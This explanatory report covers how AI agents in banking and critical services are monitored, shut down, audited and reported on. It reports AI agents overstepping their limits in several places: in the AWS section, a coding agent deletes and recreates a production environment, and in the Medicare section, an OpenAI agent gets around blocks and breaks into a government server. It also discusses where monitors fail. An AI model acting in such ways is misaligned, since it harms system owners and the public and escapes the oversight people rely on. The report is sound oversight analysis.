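The 19,000 actions a day that the bank does not escalate run under human monitoring. They average one every four and a half seconds, too fast for anyone to judge each one. The employee therefore watches for alerts from software that checks the log for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in releases to new recipients. The software can also put an action on hold until someone has looked at it.

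The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's recommendations on oversight. An AI monitor can work at the agent's speed, but if both run on the same model, a misleading document may cause errors in both.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that checks an agent's actions without calling a language model. It tracks where each file's contents came from and compares the result of an action with the user's original restriction. In a test, it flagged 107 of 120 violations and 5 of 120 legitimate actions. When the monitor could also block actions, one agent carried out unauthorised actions in 6 of 120 attacks, down from 52. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. These results are good, but the agents used small models and the researchers wrote the attacks in advance.

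The monitor caught 86% of the violations that developed over several steps when it had a complete record, and 64% when part of the record was missing. When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's restriction, it caught only 38% and raised more false alarms. A bank therefore has to tell its monitoring software what each agent must not do, rather than rely on general warnings about "sensitive" actions.

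False alarms can use up the time that the bank hoped to save. A false alarm rate of five in 120, or about 4%, would produce more than 800 false alarms a day if the monitor checked all 20,000 actions. At four minutes each, reviewing those alone would take about 56 hours. A bank would probably check only actions with real consequences, but it would still have to balance missed errors against wasted reviews.

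### Shutdown and reversal

Suppose an alert shows that the agent has released several payments to the same fraudster. An employee orders a shutdown, but switching off the agent's program may not be enough to prevent further actions. Stephen T, who replied to the FSB's consultation as an individual, writes that the bank must also cancel the agent's credentials, end its open sessions, remove its access to tools and do the same for any agents it has started. He recommends regular drills and a target time for the whole process.

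He also cites a 2026 survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, in which 34% of 230 US banking professionals named shutdown procedures as the AI risk for which their bank was least prepared. Another 38% named reporting AI failures to regulators. Banks whose employees did not name shutdown procedures may also lack a shutdown that works, since those employees may simply have been more worried about another risk.

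Stopping the agent can also cause harm. If the bank has moved its dispute investigators to other jobs, held payments will pile up, and some of them may be wages or rent. Stopping an agent that keeps a power network or a hospital's systems running would be more serious. AIUC recommends that staff be able to pause an agent, restrict it or move it to a safe state, and that the firm test whether this works. The bank could stop the payment agent from releasing money but let it keep gathering evidence, with employees making every decision. The service would then continue slowly, provided the bank still had enough people who knew how to do the work.

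Shutting down the agent does not undo its earlier actions. The bank has to find the wrong releases in the log before it can reverse them. If the fault began three days earlier, the agent has taken 60,000 actions since then, far too many for employees to read. Software can narrow the search if the log is complete. Even then, the recipient may have already withdrawn the money. This is why the cyber security agencies want people to approve hard-to-reverse actions in advance, according to TechInformed.

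### The three lines of responsibility

Banks commonly divide responsibility for controls among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. The business unit that uses the agent sets the agent's limits, provides the reviewers and answers for the agent's mistakes. Independent risk staff challenge the business unit's decisions. They might argue that a $500 limit is too high, or refuse to let the agent start until the bank has tested it further. Internal audit checks whether the other two groups did their jobs and whether the controls worked.

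AIUC describes a similar division for agents that could do serious harm. It adds that a firm should bring in a qualified outsider if its own staff lack the skills, independence or access to evidence, which could easily happen when a supplier built the agent.

The three groups have different managers, but they all rely on the action log. The business unit reads it to see whether the $4,000 release was correct. Risk staff use it to count how often employees overrule the agent. Internal audit picks a sample of releases and checks that each has an approval. If the log omits the document that misled the agent, all three groups miss the error, because the business unit sees a reasonable decision, the risk staff see a request that nobody overruled, and the auditors see a valid approval. An outside auditor who samples the log would probably miss it too.

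The bank needs evidence that does not come from the agent's own log. Customer complaints, the payment system's accounts and the credential-checking software's records can all reveal a mismatch with that log. TechInformed reports that the cyber security agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to cross-check what agents report. It would also help if the business unit could not edit the log or decide alone what goes into it.

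### Matching review to risk: agent-written code

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes a way to decide how closely people should check code that an agent writes for a bank or another regulated firm. It ranks individual coding tasks into tiers, whereas the OCC's tiers rank a bank's AI systems.

The scheme assigns each task to one of three tiers based on four questions: whether the code affects a function for which a regulator requires human oversight, how close the code is to customers, whether the firm can undo the change without harming customers, and whether the work involves personal data. Software applies fixed rules to the answers to assign the tier.

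| Tier | Kang's example | What people do | Time in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lower the threshold for approving a loan | Approve the approach before the agent writes the code, then approve its release | About 4 hours |
| 2 | Add a date filter to the mobile banking app | Approve the release | About 45 minutes |
| 3 | Make internal software retry a failed step | Nothing, unless monitoring finds a problem | About 8 minutes |

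In every tier, the firm records the test results, the security checks and how it classified the task. In Tiers 1 and 2, the record must also include the reviewer's identity and a signed approval. Kang bases the scheme mainly on the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy, which requires human involvement when AI is used to approve transfers. At the invented bank, a change to the code that sets the $500 limit would therefore belong in Tier 1. The scheme covers only how a firm writes and installs code, so it does not apply when the agent releases money.

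A type of task can move to a lighter tier after at least 20 releases in a row without problems, if reviewers rejected fewer than 5% of the changes and independent compliance staff agree. It moves back up immediately after a security incident or other warning sign. The 5% condition is weak because reviewers who have stopped checking also reject few changes. Kang recognises the danger of tired reviewers and suggests tracking how long they take and how often they change anything.

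The published rules also have a flaw. Kang claims that a higher risk can never lead to lighter review, but the software stops at the first rule that fits, and it checks for direct contact with customers before it checks whether the code feeds a regulated function. Internal code that directly feeds such a function goes to Tier 1. If customers also used that code directly, it would go to the lighter Tier 2 despite the higher risk. Reordering the rules would fix this, but the error shows why a firm should compare the software's classifications with human judgement before relying on them, as Kang recommends.

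No firm has tested the scheme in real use. Kang estimates that coding agents would keep 84% to 97% of the speed they have without such controls, with a central figure of 91%. The central figure is a weighted average that assumes 70% of tasks fall in Tier 3 and keep 98% of their speed, 20% fall in Tier 2 and keep 85%, and 10% fall in Tier 1 and keep 55%. It would be lower for a bank with more regulated code. Kang also found that the scheme addressed all 17 applicable requirements in the Bank of Thailand's policy, but no regulator has confirmed this, and a planned review by five to eight practitioners has not yet taken place.

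The estimate covers speed but not how many faults the reviewers would catch. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, even advanced programmers missed more than 40% of the hidden faults. If reviewers at a bank did no better, some faulty changes to its loan or payment rules would pass Tier 1 with a signed approval.

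## What outsiders learn when something goes wrong

When a cloud service fails, its customers can see that it is down and for how long, but the evidence of the cause is in the provider's own records, such as action logs and software change history. Outsiders learn the cause mainly from a post-incident report, the company's own written account of the failure, its cause and the repairs. Amazon kept its report on a December 2025 failure private, while Microsoft gave its customers a report on a much larger failure in November 2026.

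### The AWS failure of December 2025

The public first heard of the failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, about two months later, when the *Financial Times* published an account from four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that account. AWS engineers had let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make certain changes to a system that customers use. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

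AWS employees also described a second failure, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. One senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The newspaper reported that in both cases the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions.

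Amazon replied in a public post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The affected service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending.

| Point | *Financial Times*, from The Decoder | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | An engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief"; no figure given |
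| Extent | One system that customers use | One service in one of two regions in mainland China |
| Approval | No second person had to approve | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Second failure | Yes, involving Q Developer | It did not affect a customer-facing AWS service |

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon does not deny that engineers were using Kiro, but called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence". If the employees are right about what Kiro did, the failure required both an engineer's excessive access, which Amazon calls the cause, and the agent's drastic use of it, which the employees stress.

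Amazon argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. That is true of the excessive access, but less obviously true of the decision to delete the environment, which an engineer working by hand might not have made. To settle this, an outsider would need to know what the engineer asked Kiro to do, whether Kiro requested authorisation before deleting anything, and what the engineer saw on screen at that moment. Amazon has not published its internal report, which may contain the answers.

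After the failure, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and gave staff more training. According to The Decoder, these changes fit poorly with the claim of simple user error. They are weak evidence either way, because a second reviewer can catch an engineer's mistake as well as an agent's. The review requirement does suggest that Amazon thought its earlier controls had let one engineer do too much alone, with or without an agent.

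Amazon's own descriptions also differ a little. Its public post says the failure affected one of 39 regions worldwide, while its statement to The Decoder says one of two in mainland China. Both can be true, but the first makes the failure sound much smaller to a customer in China. The post calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", yet the statement says AWS added safeguards "following these events". The plural may be careless wording, or it may include an event that Amazon does not count as affecting AWS.

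Accounts from employees can be wrong too. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, dates Amazon's first reply to around 20 February and its second, about failures at its online shop, to 11 March. In the second, Amazon wrote that the newspaper had already corrected some of its claims about AI-written code. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that a user error had again caused it, which Amazon's systems had allowed to spread too far. Without the internal reports, readers have to choose between the accounts of anonymous employees and those of a company that sells the tools in question.

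### The Microsoft failure of November 2026

Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, and services that depend on it failed worldwide from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC on 13 November. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, doctors' practices and community services in Britain's National Health Service. Some operations did not go ahead, and some staff went back to paper records.

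According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), Microsoft published a preliminary report within days, but only in its Admin Center, a website for customers' account administrators. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, posted a shorter version for the public. The 15-page final report followed on 20 November. Anyone can now read it because the consultancy behind 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) posted a copy.

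Microsoft seems to report on its service failures routinely, rather than in response to bad publicity. After a 27-minute failure in April, it promised a preliminary report within two business days and a final one within five, according to a notice reproduced in Missouri S&T's *Microsoft 365 services degraded* (2026).

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the November failure to a "latent Windows defect" in its gateway servers, which pass users' requests to Exchange Online. Microsoft had introduced the defect in July, in a fix for an earlier problem. Under heavy load, the defect made many processes wait for the same locked resource (lock contention) until the server stopped responding. Microsoft's load tests missed the defect. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Lamanna's explanation that the tests mostly used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the problem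 was worse on newer machines with more cores.

The defect did no visible harm for over three months. Then, about 15 hours before the outage, a routing problem in the eastern United States led Microsoft's systems to move all traffic from Teams, its chat and meetings program, worldwide onto the gateways that also serve Exchange Online. Nearly 14% of the gateways' server capacity was already out of service. When North American traffic reached its daily peak, servers began to fail, and Microsoft's software sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which then failed too. In less than two hours, more than 80% were unresponsive. Barriers that should have confined the failure to one part of the network did not work.

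Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as they came back. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) describes the procedure engineers eventually used. They took each server out of service, restarted it, installed a patch, restarted it again and returned it to use.

This is far more than Amazon disclosed, and it lets customers judge whether the planned repairs match the cause. According to Clubic's *Microsoft confirme que certains e-mails ne sont jamais arrivés*, by the end of 2026 Microsoft will stop moving Teams traffic worldwide in response to a regional problem. In early 2027, it will divide the gateways into groups that each serve one product. Both changes address the chain of events in the report.

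The explanation changed as the investigation went on. During the outage, Microsoft said the problem came from "an earlier network capacity upgrade", as ABP Live's *Microsoft Says Network Upgrade Glitch Caused Outlook, Teams Outage* (2026) reported. The preliminary report instead attributed the outage to the July fix, and the missing 14% of capacity to "an unrelated issue from the previous day". The final report's summary attributes the missing capacity to "planned maintenance". These could be the same thing, since Lamanna wrote that routine maintenance was due to return the servers to use, but the summary no longer mentions an issue the day before.

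The final report also contradicts itself about lost email. Its opening says that no email was lost, but Clubic found that a few pages later Microsoft acknowledges that some delayed messages to personal Outlook.com accounts expired before delivery. The accounts had been inactive for more than 30 days, and the senders received a notice, but Microsoft does not say how many messages expired. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) repeated the claim that no email was lost, so many readers probably never heard about the expired messages.

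### What could confirm that AI was not involved

While its services were recovering, and before it released the preliminary report, Microsoft wrote that the failure was "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents". Nothing made public suggests otherwise. A hidden defect, an automatic switch of traffic and a shortage of servers are enough to explain the failure without an agent.

The technical explanation describes how the servers failed, but not who or what wrote the July fix or took servers out of service, so it does not prove the statement about AI. "Not related to AI" could mean that no agent acted on the live systems that week or, much more broadly, that no AI tool helped to write or test the faulty code. El Cronista reports that Microsoft ruled out "the use of AI tools", which is closer to the broader meaning.

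| Question | Evidence that could answer it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Did an AI tool help to write the July fix? | History of the code and records from coding tools | Microsoft |
| Who reviewed and tested the fix? | Review comments, approvals and test plans | Microsoft |
| Why was 14% of capacity out of service? | Maintenance orders and action logs | Microsoft |
| What moved the Teams traffic? | Settings and logs of the traffic software | Microsoft |
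| When did the service fail and recover? | Records of failed connections | Microsoft, its customers and other companies |

Outsiders could check only the last of these for themselves. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both recorded errors in their connections to Microsoft 365. Those records help confirm that the outage happened but contain nothing about its cause.

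A single record could refute Microsoft's statement, such as a log entry showing that an agent made one of the changes that led to the failure. Confirming the statement is harder because an investigator would need complete records, including those from July. Even those might not reveal an agent that used an engineer's login, so a company could deny in good faith that AI was involved and still be wrong.

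A government investigator could demand these records, while a customer would normally need a contractual right to them. Microsoft could make its statement easier to test without publishing the logs by saying which systems and dates it searched, whether the search covered coding tools, and whether anyone outside the team responsible had checked the result.

The day after the Microsoft failure began, a separate fault in air traffic communications led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to halt takeoffs nationwide. Its head, Bryan Bedford, said on 14 November that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings* (2026). Investigators were still looking for the root cause. Bedford claimed less than Microsoft did, because he described only what investigators had found so far, which is usually as much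 as anyone can honestly say in the first few days.

AI can also contribute to failures without any agent acting on the system. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that AI models have found thousands of security flaws in recent months, so companies have to install more patches with less time to prepare each one. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, attributed the November outages to patching on a "much larger scale" than before. No public evidence links Microsoft's July fix to a flaw found by AI. But if another company's outage did result from patching a flaw that AI had found, no agent's action log would show the connection, and the company could truthfully say that no agent had caused the outage.

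### Who must report, and how fast

Companies decide what to disclose in voluntary reports. But the law requires some organisations to report serious failures to an authority, whether or not they tell the public. Five sets of rules matter most.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms. US banking regulators have a notification rule, usually called the 36-hour rule. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) covers US companies in sectors such as energy, health care and communications. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced AI models, not to the organisations that buy them.

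| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | A major IT incident at a financial firm | The firm's national supervisor | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of noticing it; an update within 72 hours of the first notice; a final report within a month of the latest update |
| US 36-hour rule | An IT incident that seriously disrupts a bank, or is reasonably likely to | The bank's main federal regulator | 36 hours after the bank determines that such an incident has occurred |
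| CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | The US cyber security agency, CISA | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes the incident occurred; 24 hours after a ransom payment |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving an advanced model | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
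| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident involving an advanced model | A new office in New York's financial regulator | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |

These duties take effect at different times. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. CIRCIA's deadlines bind companies only once CISA's final rule is in force. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later postponed the final version to May 2026, so a company should check its status before relying on the table.

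Cloud providers are not financial firms, so DORA's reporting duty does not apply to them directly. In the EU they report under the NIS2 directive, which requires an early warning within 24 hours of noticing a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. An outage as large as Microsoft's would almost certainly count as significant. Under the US 36-hour rule, a company that provides certain services to banks must tell the affected banks as soon as possible if an incident disrupts those services for four hours or more. It does not have to explain the cause at that stage.

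Most of these deadlines start when the organisation reaches a conclusion about its own incident. A US bank has 36 hours from when it determines that an incident is serious enough to report, not from when the incident began. DORA sets a 24-hour limit, but a firm that first considers an incident minor and changes its mind three days later has four hours from then. This is reasonable, since nobody can report a failure they have not noticed or understood. But an organisation with poor logs gets more time than one with good logs, because it takes longer to recognise that something is wrong.

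### Whether the forms ask about agents

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring disclosure of whether an agent contributed to an incident. Under the law, the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident was "associated with internal use of a frontier model", meaning one of the most advanced models. That would cover internal use of an agent running on such a model, but the question does not separate agents from other uses.

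Few incidents will ever have to be reported under SB 53. The law defines a critical safety incident mainly as one where someone is killed or injured, or where a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes such a catastrophe more likely. If a developer's internal agent interrupted a payment service for a day, the developer would usually have nothing to report. A bank that bought its agent would have no duty under this law.

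On DORA's standard form, which the European Commission adopted in October 2024, firms report an incident's root cause under five broad categories: malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error and external events. None is specific to AI. The invented bank could put a wrong payment under system failure if the model caused it, human error if an employee mistyped the limit, or process failure if the reviewers had too little time. It could mention the agent in the written description, but the form doesn't require this. Firms also report whether the incident originated with an outside supplier, so a supervisor may learn that a cloud provider was involved but not that the provider's agent was.

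Under the US 36-hour rule, a bank can notify its regulator by email or telephone. There is no standard form, and the bank only has to say that an incident has happened. Regulators wanted an early warning, which a long questionnaire would delay. They can ask about agents afterwards, but they have to think to ask, because the bank doesn't have to mention agents in its notice.

CISA's proposed form concentrates on attacks, with questions about which weaknesses an attacker used and which defences were in place. It has no specific question about the company's own agents. The law defines an incident as something that harms a system "without lawful authority", which fits an intruder much better than a company's own agent that makes a mistake with permissions the company gave it. A power company could therefore reasonably conclude that this law does not require it to report an outage caused by its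 maintenance agent.

### What the public sees of mandatory reports

None of the five laws requires authorities to publish the individual reports. The European financial authorities publish anonymous totals once a year under DORA. CISA must publish anonymous findings every quarter, and the reports it receives are exempt from US freedom of information law. California also exempts its reports from public records requests and will produce an anonymous annual summary from 2027. New York's new office will also report annually. US bank regulators treat notifications under the 36-hour rule as confidential.

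Secrecy keeps details from attackers and competitors, as it does with voluntary disclosure, and firms may write more frankly if they know that lawyers will not read their reports. Anonymous totals would still help track how often agents cause trouble. But an authority can count these incidents only if its form records whether an agent was involved, or if its staff read every written description.

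Customers sometimes have a separate right to be told about an incident. Under DORA, a firm must inform its clients without undue delay when a major incident affects their financial interests. It must also tell them what it has done to limit the harm, but it does not have to say that an agent was responsible.

### Errors too small to report

Suppose the invented bank operates in the EU and its payment agent wrongly releases 200 payments of €400 each, €80,000 in total. Under DORA, an incident at a critical service is generally major if an attacker has gained access to the firm's systems or if the incident crosses at least two thresholds. One threshold is crossed if the incident affects more than 10% of the service's clients or more than 100,000 clients. Others include more than two hours of downtime and more than €100,000 in costs.

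The agent's error would probably cross none of these thresholds. The service kept running, only 200 customers lost money, and the direct loss was below €100,000. The bank could correct the error and refund the customers without filing a report. DORA does require firms to add up incidents that have the same apparent cause and occur within six months. A second error of the same size would push the combined loss over the cost threshold, but the bank would have to file a report only if the incidents also crossed another threshold.

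These thresholds suit a law meant to keep financial services running, since supervisors could not read a report on every wrong payment. They work less well as a warning about agents, because a fault that releases 200 wrong payments this month could release 20,000 next month if the bank gives the agent more work. To learn about the smaller episode, a supervisor would need to ask about it during an inspection or set a separate threshold for errors by agents.

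### Three months of silence: the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website that gives researchers totals on medical spending. The government learned of the break-in almost three months later. OpenAI is an AI developer, not a critical organisation in the sense used here, but the website belonged to one, Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare.

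Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. On 18 June, US time, it found a way to run instructions on the Medicare server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file.

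The incident did little damage. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the information it reached included health statistics and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the incident "obviously unacceptable" because the agent had found a way around the blocks it met.

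| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access to the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears about it |
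| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public |

Apparently, nobody noticed the intrusion for the first eight weeks. Services Australia had not detected it, and OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The records of what the agent had done existed all along, but OpenAI had not yet checked them for incidents like this.

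The next four weeks are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the incident and did not tell the government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A short warning in August would have let Services Australia close the weakness a month earlier, whatever the investigation later found.

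OpenAI sent the message to the agency's public address for reporting security problems, which staff checked once a day. They read it about 36 hours after it arrived and needed four more days to confirm the weakness. A named contact at the agency, or a telephone call, might have saved most of those 36 hours.

None of the five reporting laws would clearly have helped. The incident injured nobody and was far from a catastrophe, so it probably did not qualify under SB 53, and the RAISE Act was not yet in force. Even if both laws had applied, OpenAI would have reported to California and New York, not to Australia. With a 72-hour deadline for telling the affected organisation, counted from 12 August, Canberra would have heard by 15 August, almost four weeks before the actual email but still eight weeks after the break-in. Only better monitoring of the agent or the portal could have shortened those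 eight weeks.

Unlike the customers of AWS and Microsoft, Services Australia could search its own logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI's email left out, because the agent had acted on the agency's own server. Its staff began searching within days.

However, the agency was not eager to publicise the incident. On 18 September its head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without "mutual agreement". He may have wanted time to repair the site before other attackers heard about the incident. But by then both organisations that knew the details had a reason to keep quiet, and the public heard about it only because ministers decided to announce it.

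## How bank supervisors examine agents

US law lets the OCC's examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath, whether or not the bank has reported a failure. At the invented bank, they could ask for the agent inventory, the payment agent's action log and a list of every release the bank later had to reverse, none of which a customer or journalist could obtain. But the answers normally stay between the bank and the OCC. A rule that took effect in November 2026 also narrowed the range of faults that examiners can formally tell a bank to correct.

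### What an examiner can demand

The OCC must examine each national bank on site every 12 months, or every 18 months for certain small, well-capitalised banks, according to Wellman's *OCC Bulletins And Proposed Rules Provide Relief For Community Banks* (2025). A rule of September 2026 made nearly 200 more banks eligible for the longer interval, as Law360 reported in *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*. The largest banks have examiners assigned to them year-round.

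An examination does not have to cover agents. At banks with up to $30 billion in assets, OCC policy used to prescribe part of each examination, but since January 2026 examiners have chosen what to look at based on each bank's size, complexity and risks. Even a thorough examination can only sample an agent's actions. The payment agent takes 20,000 actions a day, or 7.3 million between annual examinations, so an examiner mostly has to judge the bank's controls and test them on a few cases.

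Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists what a bank should be ready to show: risk assessments, limits on what an agent may do by itself, test results, procedures for overriding it, and records of incidents and repairs. To check the action log, an examiner would do better to start from another record, such as the payment system's accounts. She could pick 50 released payments and ask the bank to show, for each one, what the agent had read, which limit applied and who approved it. If the bank could not do this for five of them, she would have found a gap that reading the log would not reveal.

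The OCC supervises only part of the industry. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Many of these banks are small, and most of the very largest banks are national. On 16 September 2026 the states' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), published its own AI framework for examiners. According to National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners*, it contains opening questions, a list of documents to request and an optional worksheet for ranking each use of AI by risk. Each state decides how much of the framework to use.

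### What follows from a finding

Examiners can respond to a weakness with anything from a remark to a legal order. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks, set new standards for these responses in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). The rule took effect on 2 November, two days before the OCC released its framework for agents. The table is based on the summary in National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026).

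| Response | When examiners can use it | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A less significant weakness | Nothing; managers need not even show it to the board |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | An actual violation of a banking or banking-related law, or an imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm | Correct the problem |
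| Formal enforcement action | A violation of law, or an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances or is likely to | Obey an order, and possibly pay a penalty |

Harm to the deposit insurance fund also counts. The agencies can require a bank to put right some violations without issuing an MRA.

In the final OCC/FDIC rule, "harm" means financial harm. US supervisors rate banks on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* points out that the rule defines financial harm by all of these except management. In their announcement, the OCC and FDIC (2026) ranked material financial risks above risks concerning policies, process and documentation.

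This matters a great deal for agents, because many of the controls on them are policies, processes such as shutdown drills, and documents such as agent inventories. If an examiner found that the invented bank's inventory still listed the payment limit as $500 when it was really $5,000, she might be able to make only an observation, unless she could show that the mistake broke a law or could seriously damage the bank's finances.

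There is a reasonable case for the rule. Banks had long complained that examiners issued MRAs inconsistently and on subjective grounds, and a bank that spends months perfecting paperwork may be no safer afterwards. But paperwork about agents often does improve safety, because staff who do not know that an agent exists, or what it can reach, cannot withdraw its permissions in an emergency.

The rule will probably lead to fewer MRAs, and fewer of them will turn into enforcement actions, according to Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs*. The Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies and some state banks, did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the Federal Reserve has been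 reviewing its existing findings since February 2026 and will close or downgrade those that do not fit its new approach.

### Why findings stay confidential

Suppose an examiner tells the invented bank that it has never tested the payment agent's shutdown. The bank generally needs the OCC's approval before it can publish this, as it does for almost any non-public OCC information, including examination reports and letters, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Sweeping Reforms To Confidential Supervisory Information And FOIA Disclosure Rules*. The same restriction covers favourable findings, so the bank cannot advertise that examiners found nothing wrong with its agent. A journalist who asked the OCC for the report would normally be refused, because US freedom of information law exempts bank examination records.

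The arguments for keeping incident reports secret also apply to examinations. Secrecy encourages banks to be frank, and disclosing a weakness could help attackers, although that danger mostly disappears once the bank has repaired the weakness. Supervisors also want secrecy because news of a criticism could lead depositors to withdraw their money from a bank that is basically sound.

In August 2026 the OCC proposed to loosen its rules on disclosing confidential information. According to Mondaq's *OCC Follows FDIC In Proposing More Practical Rules*, a bank could disclose findings without prior approval only to its affiliates, certain service providers, incoming senior executives, possible merger partners and their US lawyers and consultants, and certain non-profit organisations and trade associations. A manufacturer that pays its suppliers through the bank is not on the list, although the bank's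 software vendor might be. The information would stay protected from public disclosure, so ABA Banking Journal's *OCC proposes new requirements for releasing confidential information* (2026) overstates the change in reporting that banks could "publicly share" it under certain conditions.

The proposal would also end the heightened protection after 25 years, so the public might learn in 2051 about a criticism that examiners made in 2026. Comments closed on 5 October, according to Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026).

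Formal enforcement orders are the main exception to secrecy. The OCC publishes them in a searchable database, but it normally issues one only after a serious problem. If the database contains nothing about a bank's agents, outsiders cannot tell whether examiners never looked at them, looked and were satisfied, or privately told the bank to make changes.

### From the April exclusion to the November framework

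At the start of 2026, US supervisors still used guidance from 2011, before AI agents existed. It had shaped how American banks did model risk management, which means documenting, testing and independently checking the models they rely on. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced that guidance. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, left generative and agentic AI out of scope because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

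The exclusion divides the invented bank's dispute process oddly. The April guidance covers a conventional statistical model that scores each payment for fraud, but not the agent that reads the score and releases the money. It would also exclude a simple script that released payments under a fixed rule, because the guidance counts rule-based software as a model only if it has some statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not mandatory, and the agencies wrote that they would not criticise a bank for departing from it.

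Banks' general duties still required them to manage the risks of their agents. A critic in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that the guidance did not settle who should govern agents inside a bank. The critic proposed testing whether a bank could name the one person accountable for each agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first". An examiner could ask any bank this now, and neither side would need technical knowledge.

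The agencies also promised to publish, "in the near future", a request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. This would let banks, researchers and customers submit evidence before supervisors settled their approach. The request had apparently not appeared by mid-November, since Steptoe's account of the regulatory background lists the April guidance and the states' framework but doesn't mention it.

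Reuters reported in June and October that examiners were asking banks what their agents had permission to do, how the banks kept track of them and how they could shut them down. By October all three federal agencies were asking about AI controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026). The public knows about these questions only because people spoke to the press, and does not know what the banks answered.

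The OCC published its framework on 4 November, dividing the subject into 16 components, such as cybersecurity and internal audit, grouped under six "pillars". The OCC drafted it with the help of AI, had a person review and approve it, and expects to revise it regularly. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If the payment agent sends money to a fraudster, that is an operational risk like any other wrong payment, and if it misleads a customer, that is a compliance risk.

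### The payment-dispute agent under the six pillars

An examiner could use the six pillars to organise her questions about the invented bank's agent. The questions below are examples, and the OCC lets examiners choose their own.

| Pillar | What the examiner might ask |
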